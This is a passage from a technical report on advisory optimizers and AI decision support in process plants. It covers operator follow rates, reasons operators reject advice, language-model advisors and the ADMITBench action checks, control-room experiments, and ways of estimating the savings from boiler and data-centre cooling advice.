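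Klein reported that operators had acted on "at least two" alerts since the model went into use. Most accounts lack such direct evidence that operators acted. But we don't know how many alerts there were, so we can't tell whether operators acted on most of them or very few. We also don't know what they did in response, or whether they would have noticed those dips in time without the alerts.

In two other parts of the pilot, accuracy was a poor guide to a model's usefulness. One model predicted the level in the drums where coke collects, with 75% accuracy. The refinery dropped it because the decision to switch drums also depended on conditions outside the model. Another predicted when the heater's tubes would need spalling, a procedure that removes coke from inside them. Its accuracy was also about 75%, but its output closely matched the operators' experience, and Klein thought it had strong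 potential for scheduling the work.

The fourth part gives guidance on more than 300 of the coker's tags, based on past alarms, earlier responses and plant diagrams. TotalEnergies' experts checked and approved the guidance. Klein considered it most valuable for new operators, and it is still under extended evaluation. All four parts involved warnings or guidance on events, so even a 100% follow rate at Port Arthur would be weak evidence of whether operators follow recommended economic setpoints.

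The table gives the best available evidence on operators' actions in each case.

| System | Who reported it | Period | Action reported | Out of how many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suncor's site-wide advisor | Phan and colleagues, mostly IBM | One month | None | Not reported |
| Chevron's gas wells | Supplier's executives, in JPT | First year | Engineers reviewed every recommendation | Neither approvals nor total reported |
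| Bagdad grinding mill | McKinsey, a consultancy | Weeks | One major speed increase | Not reported |
| Polymer facility | Project team | Six months | 23% operator-rejection rate | Unclear, with 15 policies evaluated |
| Kobe Steel's blast furnace | Maeda and colleagues, plant owner | One episode | One response to a prediction | Not reported |
| Port Arthur steam alerts | Plant owner's engineer, in Control Global | About a year | At least two alerts | Not reported |

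These gaps leave open how often operators followed the advice, and Suncor's operators may have followed nearly all of it. But nobody can use these accounts to predict the follow rate at another plant, so a buyer should ask the supplier for the log behind any savings claim, including the recommendations that operators didn't follow.

### Language-model advisors

Some suppliers now offer assistants that operators can question in ordinary language. AspenTech's AVA, introduced in 2022, answers questions about the company's model predictive controllers. In a demonstration, a user asks why a crude-oil unit is running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. The software takes a snapshot of the controller, simulates changes to each variable, and ranks the options by how close they would bring the unit to its target.

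The simulation is there because a language model alone would be unreliable. Heiko Claussen, AspenTech's chief technologist for AI, told Chemical Processing that a language model asked to explain a controller would make something up. Simulation makes the predicted effect of an option traceable, but the prediction can still be wrong if the controller's model is wrong.

Dow tested AVA on a couple of controllers, with mixed results. Dow's experts felt its answers gave little insight beyond what their existing tools already showed. Dow hasn't released it to operators or less experienced support staff because the cost is high for the value it currently delivers, so there is no operator follow rate to report. Dow's Brian Ashcraft expects such tools to help newer engineers and operators most, so the experts who tested AVA were the people least likely to need it.

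Ashcraft also worries that an inexperienced operator might carry out a recommendation without finding out what is wrong. A unit could be underperforming because of a restricted heat exchanger, a plugging instrument or a change in feed, and the same move could have different consequences in each case. McKinsey suggests that language models can increase operators' confidence by explaining recommendations clearly. Greater confidence would help only when the recommendation is good, and a language model can also explain a bad one fluently.

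### Judging the action separately from the diagnosis

Misra, Vyas and colleagues at the company Refiant and Imperial College London argue in *ADMITBench* (2026) that tests of industrial language models should judge the action a model proposes separately from its diagnosis. An ordinary test of fault diagnosis would mark a model correct for recognizing that a reactor has lost cooling, even if the model then recommended a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow meter or comes too late.

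An advisor can also recommend a sensible action when its diagnosis is incomplete. Suppose the advisor on the methanol column can't determine whether the purity analyser has drifted or the column is off target. It would be sensible for it to advise the operator to leave the temperature alone and send a sample to the laboratory. ADMITBench accepts advice to check, wait or refer the decision to someone else when the evidence is poor or the advisor lacks authority.

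The framework turns each answer into a structured record and puts it through five checks:

1. The record is complete and consistent with the plant's description.
2. The evidence is available, current and valid.
3. The advisor understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone who does.
4. The action is within the advisor's authority and follows the procedures.
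5. A simulation or set of rules shows no unacceptable physical consequences.

An action that fails any check is ineligible and receives no overall score. Those that pass all five get

score = 0.15 × evidence + 0.15 × hazard + 0.20 × admissibility + 0.30 × consequences + 0.20 × usefulness

where each part runs from 0 to 1. Without the checks, a recommendation that exceeded the advisor's authority could score 0 for admissibility and 1 for everything else, giving a respectable 0.80. This is a good reason to apply the checks first. The weights themselves are a choice made for this release, and Misra and colleagues recommend testing whether other weights would change the ranking.

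The framework defines "advisory" more narrowly than usual. At this level, a model may explain, set priorities, suggest checks and recommend escalation, but may not issue a direct instruction to change the plant. A recommendation to move the column from 92 °C to 90 °C, subject to the operator's approval, belongs to the next level, "supervised". A plant that uses the framework has to choose the right level first, or it could fail a setpoint advisor for recommending setpoint changes.

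ADMITBench so far covers a stirred reactor and a distillation column, both described by the same team, and Misra and colleagues haven't published results for any language model. The checks depend on the procedures and limits that people enter, so an action can pass because someone left out a rule. Like Rosenthal's simulated column, the framework doesn't test how operators respond.

Plants can apply the same distinction to their own logs by recording the operator's response to the diagnosis and to the action separately. Suppose operators in a trial agree with 80 of 100 diagnoses but carry out only 40 of the recommended actions. If the system has a single "accept" button, the log might show 80% acceptance, although the advice changed the plant's settings at most 40 times. Engineers should then review the 40 cases in which operators agreed about the fault but did something else, because those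 operators may have known a better remedy.

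## Finding out why recommendations are ignored or followed in part

An operator may agree that the methanol column is wasting steam and still leave the tray temperature at 92 °C. The reasons EPRI gives for plants abandoning optimizers, such as new burners or the departure of the person who championed the system, do little to explain why an operator refuses a single recommendation. To find out, engineers can ask six questions, in order, about each recommendation that operators ignored or followed in part.

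| Question | What the logs would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator see the advice? | Nobody opened it, or only after the time window had passed | Put it beside the control it concerns, and signal only real changes |
| Was it still valid? | Rerunning the optimizer with data from the moment of reading gives different advice | Give each recommendation an expiry time |
| Was it feasible? | The controller was in manual, or the setting moved and stopped at an equipment limit | Feed current limits and equipment status to the optimizer |
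| Did the operator know something the model didn't? | The operator gave a reason, and maintenance, laboratory or tank records confirm it | Add the missing fact to the model, or let operators enter it |
| Was there time? | Refusals cluster around alarms and load changes | Send fewer recommendations and make them quicker to check and enter |
| Did the operator have a reason to act? | Operators with time to spare refuse sound moves towards a limit but accept similar moves away from it | Change who answers for the risk and who gets credit for the saving |

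The order of the questions matters because the early ones are easy to answer and don't concern the operator's attitude. In a hypothetical month with 100 ignored recommendations, operators might never have opened 25. Another 15 had expired, 10 were infeasible, 15 conflicted with good information the operators had, and 20 arrived when operators were too busy. Only the remaining 15 would raise a question about motivation, but a manager who saw all 100 as refusals might have started with that question.

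### Advice that nobody could have followed

Operators often fail to notice advice, even when it is the main new feature on the screen. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants in a simulated control room didn't immediately notice an AI system's suggestions. Participants also often forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion, so a missing click doesn't prove that nobody read it. A plant can ask operators about a sample of unacknowledged recommendations before their shift ends.

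Software can also pass a recommendation as feasible when it would not work. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which language-model agents respond to faults in a chemical process, a check confirms that the system can represent and send a proposed command. The agents may, for example, change the target of any of eight control loops within a set range. Passing the check doesn't mean that the command will bring the process back to normal or prevent a shutdown. Misra and colleagues similarly limit each of their verdicts to one action under one version of the plant's recorded rules. The log should therefore include the version of the limits the software used. If the steam valve reached its minimum opening at 91 °C, the operator made half the recommended move because of the valve and should not be criticized for being too cautious.

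### What the operator knew

A recommendation can pass all these tests and still be wrong. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident at an air separation plant in Nanjing that supplies oxygen to a steelworks. A predictive controller was changing the plant's load in closed loop. An engineer's calibration had left one of its most important measurements about 2.6% below the true value. The controller responded to the false reading, and nitrogen began to block part of the plant.

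The operators didn't recognize that the controller was behaving abnormally until an alarm sounded. They then switched it off, but their manual response was too slow to prevent a serious blockage. The upset lasted six hours, during which the plant discharged a large amount of argon and its oxygen was far off specification.

If the controller had been advisory, an operator who distrusted the reading and refused the advice might have prevented the accident, but the refusal would have lowered the follow rate. The advisor's log wouldn't have shown that the operator was right, because it would have contained the same false reading. Engineers therefore have to compare refusals with sources the model doesn't use, such as calibration records, laboratory samples and reports from people outside the control room.

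### When using the aid costs more than it saves

An operator at the Nanjing plant typically makes 80 to 100 control actions during a 20-minute load change, or one every 12 to 15 seconds. A recommendation that takes two minutes to check would use the time for about ten of these actions.

Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, argued that leaving an aid unused can be the best strategy once the effort of using it is counted. The argument, also made in a 1993 paper of the same title, began with an unexpected result from a laboratory helicopter simulation. One person flew a scout helicopter while typing commands to four others. An autopilot could fly the scout, though more slowly than a good pilot. Its designers expected people to switch it on before typing and take over again afterwards.

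None of the five people tested based their use of the autopilot on whether they had to type. Two used it almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched it on and off regardless of the typing. Switching it on took 5 to 10 seconds and most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15 seconds, so handing over the flying could take longer than the typing.

Kirlik modelled the choice of whether to use the autopilot as a Markov decision process, which is used to find the best action in each state when actions affect which state comes next. Each state was defined by whether the autopilot was on and whether the pilot had to type. The autopilot earned 1 point a second. Manual flight earned more for a skilled pilot, but it earned nothing while the pilot was typing. Periods of typing averaged 10 seconds, with an average of 40 seconds between them, and switching the autopilot off took 1 second.

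For a pilot who flies 40% better than the autopilot, a simplified calculation from these averages gives the points earned per second:

- always flying manually: (1.4 × 40) ÷ 50 = 1.12
- using the autopilot only while typing, with 1 second to switch it on: (1.4 × 40 + 1 × 10) ÷ 52 = 1.27
- the same strategy, with 8 seconds to switch it on: 66 ÷ 59 = 1.12

The advantage disappears at about 8 seconds, close to the 7 seconds in Kirlik's full model. These figures assume that the typing can wait. When Kirlik added a penalty of 5 points for each second of delay, switching to the autopilot for typing was worthwhile only if the switch took a second or less.

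The model shows that the pilots' behaviour could have been sensible, but not that they reasoned this way. Kirlik couldn't measure the penalty for delay, and five volunteers in a helicopter game are little evidence about plant operators. The autopilot helped only during a short typing session, whereas a new setpoint can save steam for hours after someone enters it. Kirlik's argument therefore applies best to advice that soon expires.

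The methanol column illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Moving from 92 °C to 90 °C saves 0.3 tonnes of steam an hour, or $6 an hour at $20 a tonne. The feed will change in two hours, so the move is worth $12. The operator needs 12 minutes to read the advice, check the analyser and the feed schedule, enter the new temperature and watch the result. Meanwhile, a neighbouring unit is changing load, and each minute the operator spends on it prevents an average of $1.50 in off-specification product.

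net value = (saving per hour × hours valid) − (minutes of attention × value of a minute)

= (6 × 2) − (12 × 1.50) = −$6

During the load change, the operator should ignore the advice even though it is correct. The same move would gain $9 on a quiet night, when a minute of the operator's time might be worth only $0.25. Even during the load change, it would gain $30 if the advice stayed valid for eight hours, or $6 if a better display cut the work to four minutes.

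This explanation can be tested by comparing busy and quiet periods. If effort is the problem, operators should follow more advice when they have fewer alarms and other moves to deal with, and the difference should be largest for recommendations with small savings. Operators who distrust the system would refuse its advice even in quiet periods.

One remedy is to withhold recommendations that would save less than a set minimum. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) suggests that leaving out low-value or low-confidence advice may improve the average quality of what remains. Withholding advice can also suppress correct recommendations, so the plant should check how much the withheld ones would have saved in total.

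### Blame for upsets, little credit for savings

Operators with plenty of time may still have a good personal reason to refuse a recommendation. Suppose the column is already close to its purity limit, and moving closer would save another $6 an hour, or $48 over a shift. The move would also raise the chance of an off-specification tank by half a percentage point, and such a tank costs $5,000 to reprocess. The expected loss is $25, so the plant would gain $23 on average.

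If managers notice a tenth of the saving but hold the operator responsible for the whole loss, the move is worth $4.80 − $25 = −$20.20 to the operator. The opposite move, towards purer product, costs the plant $48 in steam and avoids $25 of risk. The plant loses $23, but under the same assumption the operator gains $20.20. Uneven incentives can therefore make an operator refuse a profitable move and accept a wasteful one, even if the operator trusts the software.

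Operators favour partial moves. Going to 91 °C when the system recommends 90 °C looks cooperative and keeps some of the margin, but making half the recommended change can lose much more than half the benefit when several settings have to change together.

There is little published evidence on these incentives in process plants, but building operation is a comparable case. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) points out that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort and have to explain failures to tenants or regulators. It argues that they will disable a system they don't trust, but offers this as a design principle and reports no measurements.

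A preference for safe margins doesn't prove that incentives are to blame, either. In the example, the move is profitable for the plant only if it adds less than about 0.96 percentage points of risk (48 ÷ 5,000). An operator who has seen that column react badly to rain may have a better estimate of the added risk than the half point used in the calculation. Before blaming incentives, engineers should check how often the product went off specification at similar settings.

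If the risk really is small, managers can approve the smaller margin in advance and take responsibility for upsets that occur within it. They can also show each crew what its moves saved. Paying a bonus for a high follow rate would be a mistake, because operators would earn it by accepting bad advice as well as good.

### The Torino control-room experiments

Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and their partners ran the formaldehyde-plant experiment to test how AI advice affects people's response to faults. Four groups of 23 people, mostly students, had an hour of training and then worked through three faults. The first group had paper procedures and unprioritized alarms. The second had paper procedures and prioritized alarms, and the third had on-screen procedures and prioritized alarms. The fourth had everything the third had, plus an AI system that detected faults early,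 described their likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of adding the AI. *Managing the unexpected* reports these results, with 21 people analysed in each group:

| Fault | Significantly better with AI | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure controller fails | Reaction and recovery times, number of alarms, overall performance | Accuracy of the final setting, consequences for the plant |
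| Nitrogen supply to the tank fails | Reaction, response and recovery times, accuracy, number of alarms, consequences, overall performance | Error rate |
| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | None of the performance measures | Accuracy, reaction time, time before overheating, consequences, error rate |

The AI helped with the two simpler faults but made little detectable difference in the hardest scenario, an alarm flood, where people most needed help. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that advice that works for a single fault will also work during an alarm flood. In that scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none managed to, and the advice on the screen had to compete with the same alarms for their attention.

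The evidence on workload is mixed too. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, people with the AI reported a lower workload but scored lower on awareness of what was happening in the plant. Averaged over all three faults, the consequences for the plant were nearly the same with and without the AI. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed 41 participants and found smaller pupils in the AI group, which they interpret as a sign of lower mental load. However, pupils also respond to light, and the two groups looked at different screens. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups.

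The AI also did not seem to make people feel better supported by their procedures. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the AI group's average ratings of procedure support for the three faults were 4.26, 3.98 and 3.10 out of 7. The group with on-screen procedures alone averaged 4.23, 4.15 and 3.32, and chance could explain all three differences.

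### How the presentation affects following

Some participants abandoned the AI's advice mainly because of how it was displayed. The AI's steps were a shortened version of the procedures on the same display, and people who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted and stopped using the AI. Others took a recommended step, saw no sign that it had worked, and switched to a different and sometimes incorrect procedure. A plant could avoid both problems by linking each recommendation to the matching step in the procedure and showing when the process should respond. On the methanol column, for example, the display might show that no visible change is expected for 20 minutes.

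Amazu and colleagues also recommend hiding the AI's suggestions at first, so that operators use their own judgement and ask for help only if they need it. They didn't test this. During faults, it could slow operators' reactions, and faster reactions were the AI's clearest benefit. It makes more sense for economic setpoints, where a few minutes' delay costs little. The system could ask the operator to enter an intended temperature before it shows the recommended one. This would also record what the operator would have done without the advice.

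Experience may affect who follows recommendations, but the Torino data are mixed. Among a handful of participants the researchers examined closely, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, and those who knew it least preferred the AI. Across the whole sample, however, people more familiar with control rooms used the AI more. One participant ignored the AI, failed the task and still gave it a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what people did. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas (2024) have made the experiment's data public.

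Adding a written reason to a recommendation may not make operators much more likely to follow it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose pension portfolios and then received an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no statistically significant difference to how close their final choices were to the recommendation. People whose first choices were far from the recommendation mostly stayed far from it. This result may not apply to plant operators, who can check a claim about steam flow much sooner than a saver can check one about retirement income.

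Another option is to show operators the model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends involving operators in the design from the start, or else training them to interpret the uncertainty or flagging unreliable predictions for them. This advice comes from the system's developers, who don't report testing it on operators. For a setpoint advisor, a simple flag on very uncertain recommendations would probably be enough.

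### Justified rejection and resistance

Rejecting a recommendation is justified if the operator had good grounds for it at the time, whereas resistance means refusing advice regardless of its quality. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) predicts that people's use of an aid depends partly on how reliable it is compared with doing the job by hand. On that view, an operator who refuses an aid less reliable than their own judgement is behaving sensibly. But operators may misjudge the aid's reliability or their own, so data are needed to compare the two.

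*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a suitable measure, which counts only cases in which a person first disagreed with the AI and calculates acceptance separately for correct and incorrect advice. Suppose two crews each disagree at first with 100 recommendations, of which 70 later prove sound and 30 unsound, and each crew eventually accepts 48. The first accepts 42 of the sound ones (60%) and 6 of the unsound ones (20%). The second accepts 34 (49%) and 14 (47%). Only the first crew is telling good advice from bad. The second crew's refusals are almost unrelated to whether the advice is sound, and it may need better information more than persuasion.

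To decide which recommendations were sound, engineers can restate both the model's recommendation and the operator's objection as claims that the plant's records could contradict. Neither the model's output nor the operator's experience is enough evidence by itself. If the operator wrote "feed tank changes at 11:00", engineers can check whether the tank changed and rerun the optimizer with the new feed. If it still recommends 90 °C, the tank change didn't justify the refusal. If it now recommends 92 °C, the operator was right and the feed schedule should be added to the model.

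Plant records cannot settle some disagreements between operators and the model. An operator may say that the column floods below 91 °C, although nobody has run it at those temperatures for years. The model has no data from that range either, so its prediction deserves no more weight than the operator's claim. A supervised trial could test both by lowering the temperature in half-degree steps and stopping if the pressure drop reaches an agreed limit.

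The review should judge each decision by what people could have known at the time, because luck can make a good refusal look bad or a poor one look good. It should also include a random sample of accepted recommendations, since a faulty analyser can make those wrong too, and there will be no written objection to prompt an investigation.

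## Estimating what the advice is worth

Suppliers often quote the extra profit a plant would make if an advisory system kept it at the best settings all the time. The plant will get less, because some advice is wrong, operators don't follow all of it, and settings go out of date. Engineers can estimate the likely benefit by lowering the quoted figure to account for each of these losses in turn.

### From the potential to the likely benefit

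In this invented example, the potential is $1,000,000 a year.

| Question | Share kept | Benefit left |
|---|---|---|
| What would perfect operation be worth? | – | $1,000,000 |
| How often is the advice valid? | 80% | $800,000 |
| How often do operators follow it? | 50% | $400,000 |
| For how much of the interval does the setting stay current? | 60% | $240,000 |

The interval is the time from one recommendation to the next. If the optimizer runs every two hours, 60% of the interval is 72 minutes. The other 48 minutes might be 20 minutes before the operator enters the setting and 28 minutes at the end, after the feed has changed.

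Long intervals between recommendations can increase this loss. *WRF 5121 Final Report Overview* describes pilots at three wastewater plants, all advisory because of cybersecurity concerns. One recommends a dose of alum, a chemical that removes phosphorus, once a day, and another recommends dissolved oxygen setpoints twice a day. If the best alum dose stayed the same for only 14 hours (an invented figure), a daily recommendation would be up to date 58% of the time. Advice every 12 hours would avoid most of the loss, but operators would have twice as many changes to enter.

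The potential is often the least certain number in the table. Engineers can calculate it by running the optimizer on a year of past data, but this tends to overstate the potential because the optimizer favours settings whose results the model overestimates. A published total, such as Suncor's tens of millions of dollars a year, is hard to use unless the reader knows which of these reductions it already includes.

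A cheaper repair might also achieve the savings expected from the advice. At Plant Hammond, steam temperatures and pressures ran below their design setpoints on average, which cost an estimated $250,000 a year. Engineers adapted a boiler optimizer to recommend better steam conditions. They tested it in open loop in January 2002, and Turner and Mayes report that the results "were not positive", partly because the unit's load kept changing. Turner and Mayes also point out that the ordinary boiler controls are supposed to hold these setpoints, so redesigning the control loops might recover the money without any advice.

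The $240,000 excludes running costs. EPRI estimates that support takes 10% to 20% of an engineer's time, which would be $15,000 to $30,000 a year if an engineer costs $150,000. Recalibration and licences cost extra. The benefit also stops if the plant abandons the system, as many power stations did.

### Factors that depend on each other

Multiplying the percentages gives the right answer only if they are independent. Suppose the $1,000,000 is spread evenly over 100 recommendations, of which 80 are valid, and operators follow 50. If they can't tell good advice from bad, they follow 40 valid recommendations and 10 invalid ones, and the benefit is $240,000 as before. If all 50 they follow are valid, the benefit is $300,000. If they follow all 20 invalid ones and only 30 valid ones, it is $180,000.

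That calculation still treats bad advice as harmless. If following an invalid recommendation costs as much as following a valid one saves, the three results, all at a 50% follow rate, become $180,000, $300,000 and $60,000.

The value of a recommendation can also be correlated with whether operators follow it. On the methanol column, the most profitable advice is to run closer to the purity limit, which is also the advice operators like least. If half of the recommendations account for 80% of the potential benefit and operators follow only the other half, the benefit falls to $96,000 (1,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6).

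Workload can instead raise the estimate. Suppose the plant is calm half the time and busy the other half, with equal potential benefit in each. In calm periods, operators follow 80% of the advice and settings stay current for 90% of the interval. In busy periods, those figures fall to 20% and 30%. The averages are still 50% and 60%, but the plant captures 39% of the potential benefit, or $312,000, rather than the 30% given by multiplying the averages, because operators follow more of the advice when settings stay current longer.

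A plant with a complete log can avoid these assumptions by adding up the recommendations one by one:

benefit = sum of (gain per hour at the setting the operator used × hours that setting stayed current)

The gain from advice is negative when the advice makes things worse. Engineers have to estimate this gain from a model, preferably one they have checked against plant records.

Operators would have made some of the moves without the display. If they make 30% of the recommended moves when they can't see the advice, the attributable follow rate is 20 percentage points and the estimate drops from $240,000 to $96,000. But if the potential comes from a year of normal operation, it already excludes the value of the moves operators made unprompted. The right multiplier is then the share of the remaining moves that operators make because of the display, which is 20 out of 70, or 29%.

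### Partial moves

How much an operator loses by going only part of the way depends on the shape of the profit curve. Near a smooth optimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best setting. An operator who makes a fraction f of the advised move therefore captures

share of the gain = 1 − (1 − f)²

Making half the move captures 75% of the gain. If profit instead rises in a straight line up to a limit, the share is f, so making half the move captures 50%.

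| Fraction of the move made | Smooth optimum | Straight line to a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | Breaks the limit |

The air supply to a boiler often has a smooth optimum, since too little air leaves carbon unburnt and too much carries heat up the stack. The saving on the methanol column is closer to linear, because each step towards the purity limit saves about the same amount of steam. An operator who goes to 91 °C instead of 90 °C gets about half the saving. The last part of the move saves about as much as the first, but it also uses up the safety margin.

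A follow rate that counts only full moves can therefore make the advice look less valuable than it is. If operators make the full move for 30% of valid recommendations, half the move for 40%, and no move for the rest, the follow rate is 30%, which would give a benefit of $144,000 in the original example. Counting the partial moves raises the benefit to $240,000 if profit rises in a straight line with the size of the move, and to $288,000 near a smooth optimum.

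### Settings that have to move together

Partial adoption is more dangerous when two settings depend on each other. Let x be the coal sent to one row of burners and y the air for that row, on scales where 0 is the present setting and 1 is the advised one. Suppose the loss is

loss = (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² − 1.6(x − 1)(y − 1)

The last term reduces the loss when both settings are too low, because the coal and air are still in roughly the right proportion.

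| Operator's action | x | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Makes both moves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes half of each move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Makes only the coal move | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes only half the coal move | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |

Changing only the coal makes the loss two and a half times as large as it would be if the operator ignored the advice. Making half of each recommended change still achieves 75% of the gain, so caution does little harm here as long as the operator applies it equally to both settings.

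If operators follow each of the two recommendations half the time, independently, they make both moves 25% of the time, one move 50% of the time and neither 25% of the time. The average loss is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is worse than the 0.4 the plant would lose with no advice. In this example, the advice reduces the average loss only when operators follow each recommendation more than 75% of the time.

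An operator who intends to make both moves can still lose money by making them slowly. If the air change comes half an hour after the coal change, the plant needs another 45 minutes at the advised settings to make up the loss.

The display should therefore present linked settings as one recommendation that the operator answers once. If the operator rejects one of the settings, the optimizer should hold it fixed and recalculate the others. With the air held at 0, the best coal setting is only 0.2, and the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.36, so the operator can see that changing the coal alone gains little.

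Linked settings can also belong to different advisors. Turner and Mayes describe a boiler optimizer that may call for more air to reduce NOx or unburnt carbon. The extra air can carry more dust through the electrostatic precipitator, which removes ash from the flue gas, so a precipitator optimizer may call for less air. Turner and Mayes suggest giving the boiler optimizer the dust-emission signal as a constraint, and auditing which settings each optimizer controls.

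### The GNOCIS boiler trials

GNOCIS, the neural-network optimizer that EPRI found at only one of about 20 sites by 2005, began with trials at two power stations. Menzies, Sorge and Stallings, who worked for organizations that developed or funded the software, reported on both in *GNOCIS a Tool for Continuous Combustion Optimization of Utility Boilers* (1996). Boilers are a hard test for an advisor because their settings are strongly linked. Menzies and colleagues wrote that improving one operating parameter usually makes another worse.

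Gaston Unit 4 in Alabama was a 270 MW coal-fired unit with 18 burners and six mills. The control system archived more than 1,000 measurements, and the team picked about 100 of them for modelling. They trained the model mostly on the latest three or four months of normal operation. Because operators rarely strayed from their usual settings, the team also ran short tests at unusual settings to widen the range over which the model could predict.

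The team planned Gaston as an advisory system, with no immediate intention of closing the loop, so they paid more attention to the operator's display and the number of settings on it, and less to automatic checks and safeguards. The display showed one recommendation for the mills then in service and another for the best combination of mills. Operators could remove a setting from the optimization, and they entered the advice through the control system's own screens.

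During the project, the team concluded that closed-loop operation would significantly improve performance and ease of use, and they upgraded the software to allow it. The upgrade also made it easier for operators to apply recommendations in open-loop (advisory) mode.

The closed-loop trial compared operation with and without GNOCIS at 250 to 270 MW, while the unit followed normal demand for power. Average boiler efficiency was 88.1% without GNOCIS and 88.5% with it. The carbon in the fly ash fell by about 2.5 percentage points. The optimizer achieved this without adjusting excess oxygen, which the team had excluded.

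For the same amount of steam, that efficiency gain saves about 0.45% of the fuel, or $90,000 a year for a unit that burns $20 million of coal. Keeping to a narrow band of load removed much of the effect of load, but the coal or the weather may still have differed, and the team hadn't finished testing. Because the software entered the settings, the result estimates what the recommendations were worth when applied. Operators entering them by hand would probably have saved less.

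In the trial at Kingsnorth Unit 1, a 500 MW boiler near London, GNOCIS had a different aim, which was to minimize carbon in the ash while keeping NOx below 390 parts per million. The control system let operators adjust only seven settings: the burner tilt, the excess air and five mill settings. To test the advice, the team chose four periods of operation and asked the station's efficiency engineer and a combustion expert what advice an operator should have received. The team then compared their answers with the model's advice.

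The team concluded that GNOCIS's advice was consistent with good engineering judgement. Such tests help estimate how often advice is valid, but four periods are very few. If each counts as one test, agreement in all four would be consistent with a true rate as low as 40%. Agreement with experts also can't show that the software finds savings they would miss.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Demonstration of advanced combustion NOx control techniques for a wall-fired boiler*, the optimizer at a third site, Hammond, proved able to cut NOx by a further 10% to 15% and also improve the heat rate. The NOx cut was at the low end of the 10% to 35% that *GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system* gave as the developers' goal. The Department of Energy summary doesn't specify whether operators or the software applied the settings, so we can't tell from it what advisory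 mode contributed.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used both advice and direct control on the same kind of equipment, the cooling systems in its data centres. Cooling a data centre involves decisions about pumps, chillers and cooling towers similar to those in a process plant.

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the advisory stage. DeepMind, Google's AI research company, trained neural networks on past sensor data to predict energy use, and used separate networks to check that temperature and pressure would stay within limits over the next hour. The team switched the recommendations on and off at a working data centre, and Evans and Gao report a consistent 40% reduction in cooling energy while they were on. Their graph of a typical day shows energy use falling soon after the recommendations started and rising again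 as soon as they stopped.

By 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say the move from advice to direct control came from operators' feedback. The advice had taught operators some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but applying it took too much effort and supervision. The new system chose actions every five minutes, which would be 144 sets in a 12-hour shift. The advice was apparently good enough for operators to want the savings, so it was the work of entering it that limited its use.

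Gamble and Gao report an improvement of 12% when direct control began and about 30% after nine months. It's tempting to subtract 30% from 40% and conclude that advice saved more than direct control, but the two figures differ in several ways:

| | Advice, 2016 | Direct control, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | Energy used per ton of cooling |
| Baseline | The same site with recommendations off | Past operation before AI control |
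| Sites | One live data centre | Several data centres |
| Period | A typical test day shown | Nine months |
| Operating limits | Set to avoid breaking operating constraints | Deliberately narrower, for safety |

Reported savings can differ simply because they use different measures. If the servers need 10% less cooling one week, the energy used for cooling may fall by about 10% while the energy per ton of cooling stays the same. The 2016 announcement also gives a third measure, a 15% reduction in overhead, which is all the energy a data centre uses beyond what its computers need, including electrical losses. For a site whose overhead is 12% of its computing energy (an invented figure), a 15% cut in overhead would reduce total energy use by only 1.6%.

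The 2018 baseline is also unclear. If it already included the benefit of the advice, the 30% reduction was in addition to that benefit. For example, if advice had cut the energy per ton from 100 to 80, direct control would then have cut it to 56, a total reduction of 44%. If the baseline came from before the advice, the total reduction is 30%.

Gamble and Gao credit learning from more data for the rise from 12% to 30%. But the seasons also changed over those nine months, and one of Google's operators said the software had learned to use winter weather to make colder water, so some of the rise may have come from the weather.

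### Testing the benefit on a real plant

To measure the benefit of the advice, a plant can display it in some periods and hide it in others, in random order, as it would to measure whether operators follow it. The periods may need to be longer, because the plant needs time to respond after the operator does.

The right length for each period with or without the advice depends on how long the effects last. Cooling energy at Google's site changed within hours, so one day could include both kinds of period. Soot takes longer to build up in a boiler. An advisor at Hammond told operators when to clean the boiler's tubes with jets of steam, and it showed that the unit could run with half the usual cleaning. If that advice had been switched on and off on alternate days, each day's result would have depended partly on soot left from the day before.

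Turner and Mayes suggest judging that advisor by how much cleaning the plant gets per unit of steam, because steam use alone would also fall if operators let the boiler get dirty. Similarly, a test of the methanol column should measure profit, or energy per tonne of product that meets the specification.

The trial should again leave out the first few hours of each period. It should also start every period from the same standard settings, so that savings from earlier advice don't count towards the periods without it.

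Random ordering still leaves chance differences in feed, load and weather. Engineers can correct for them with a regression such as

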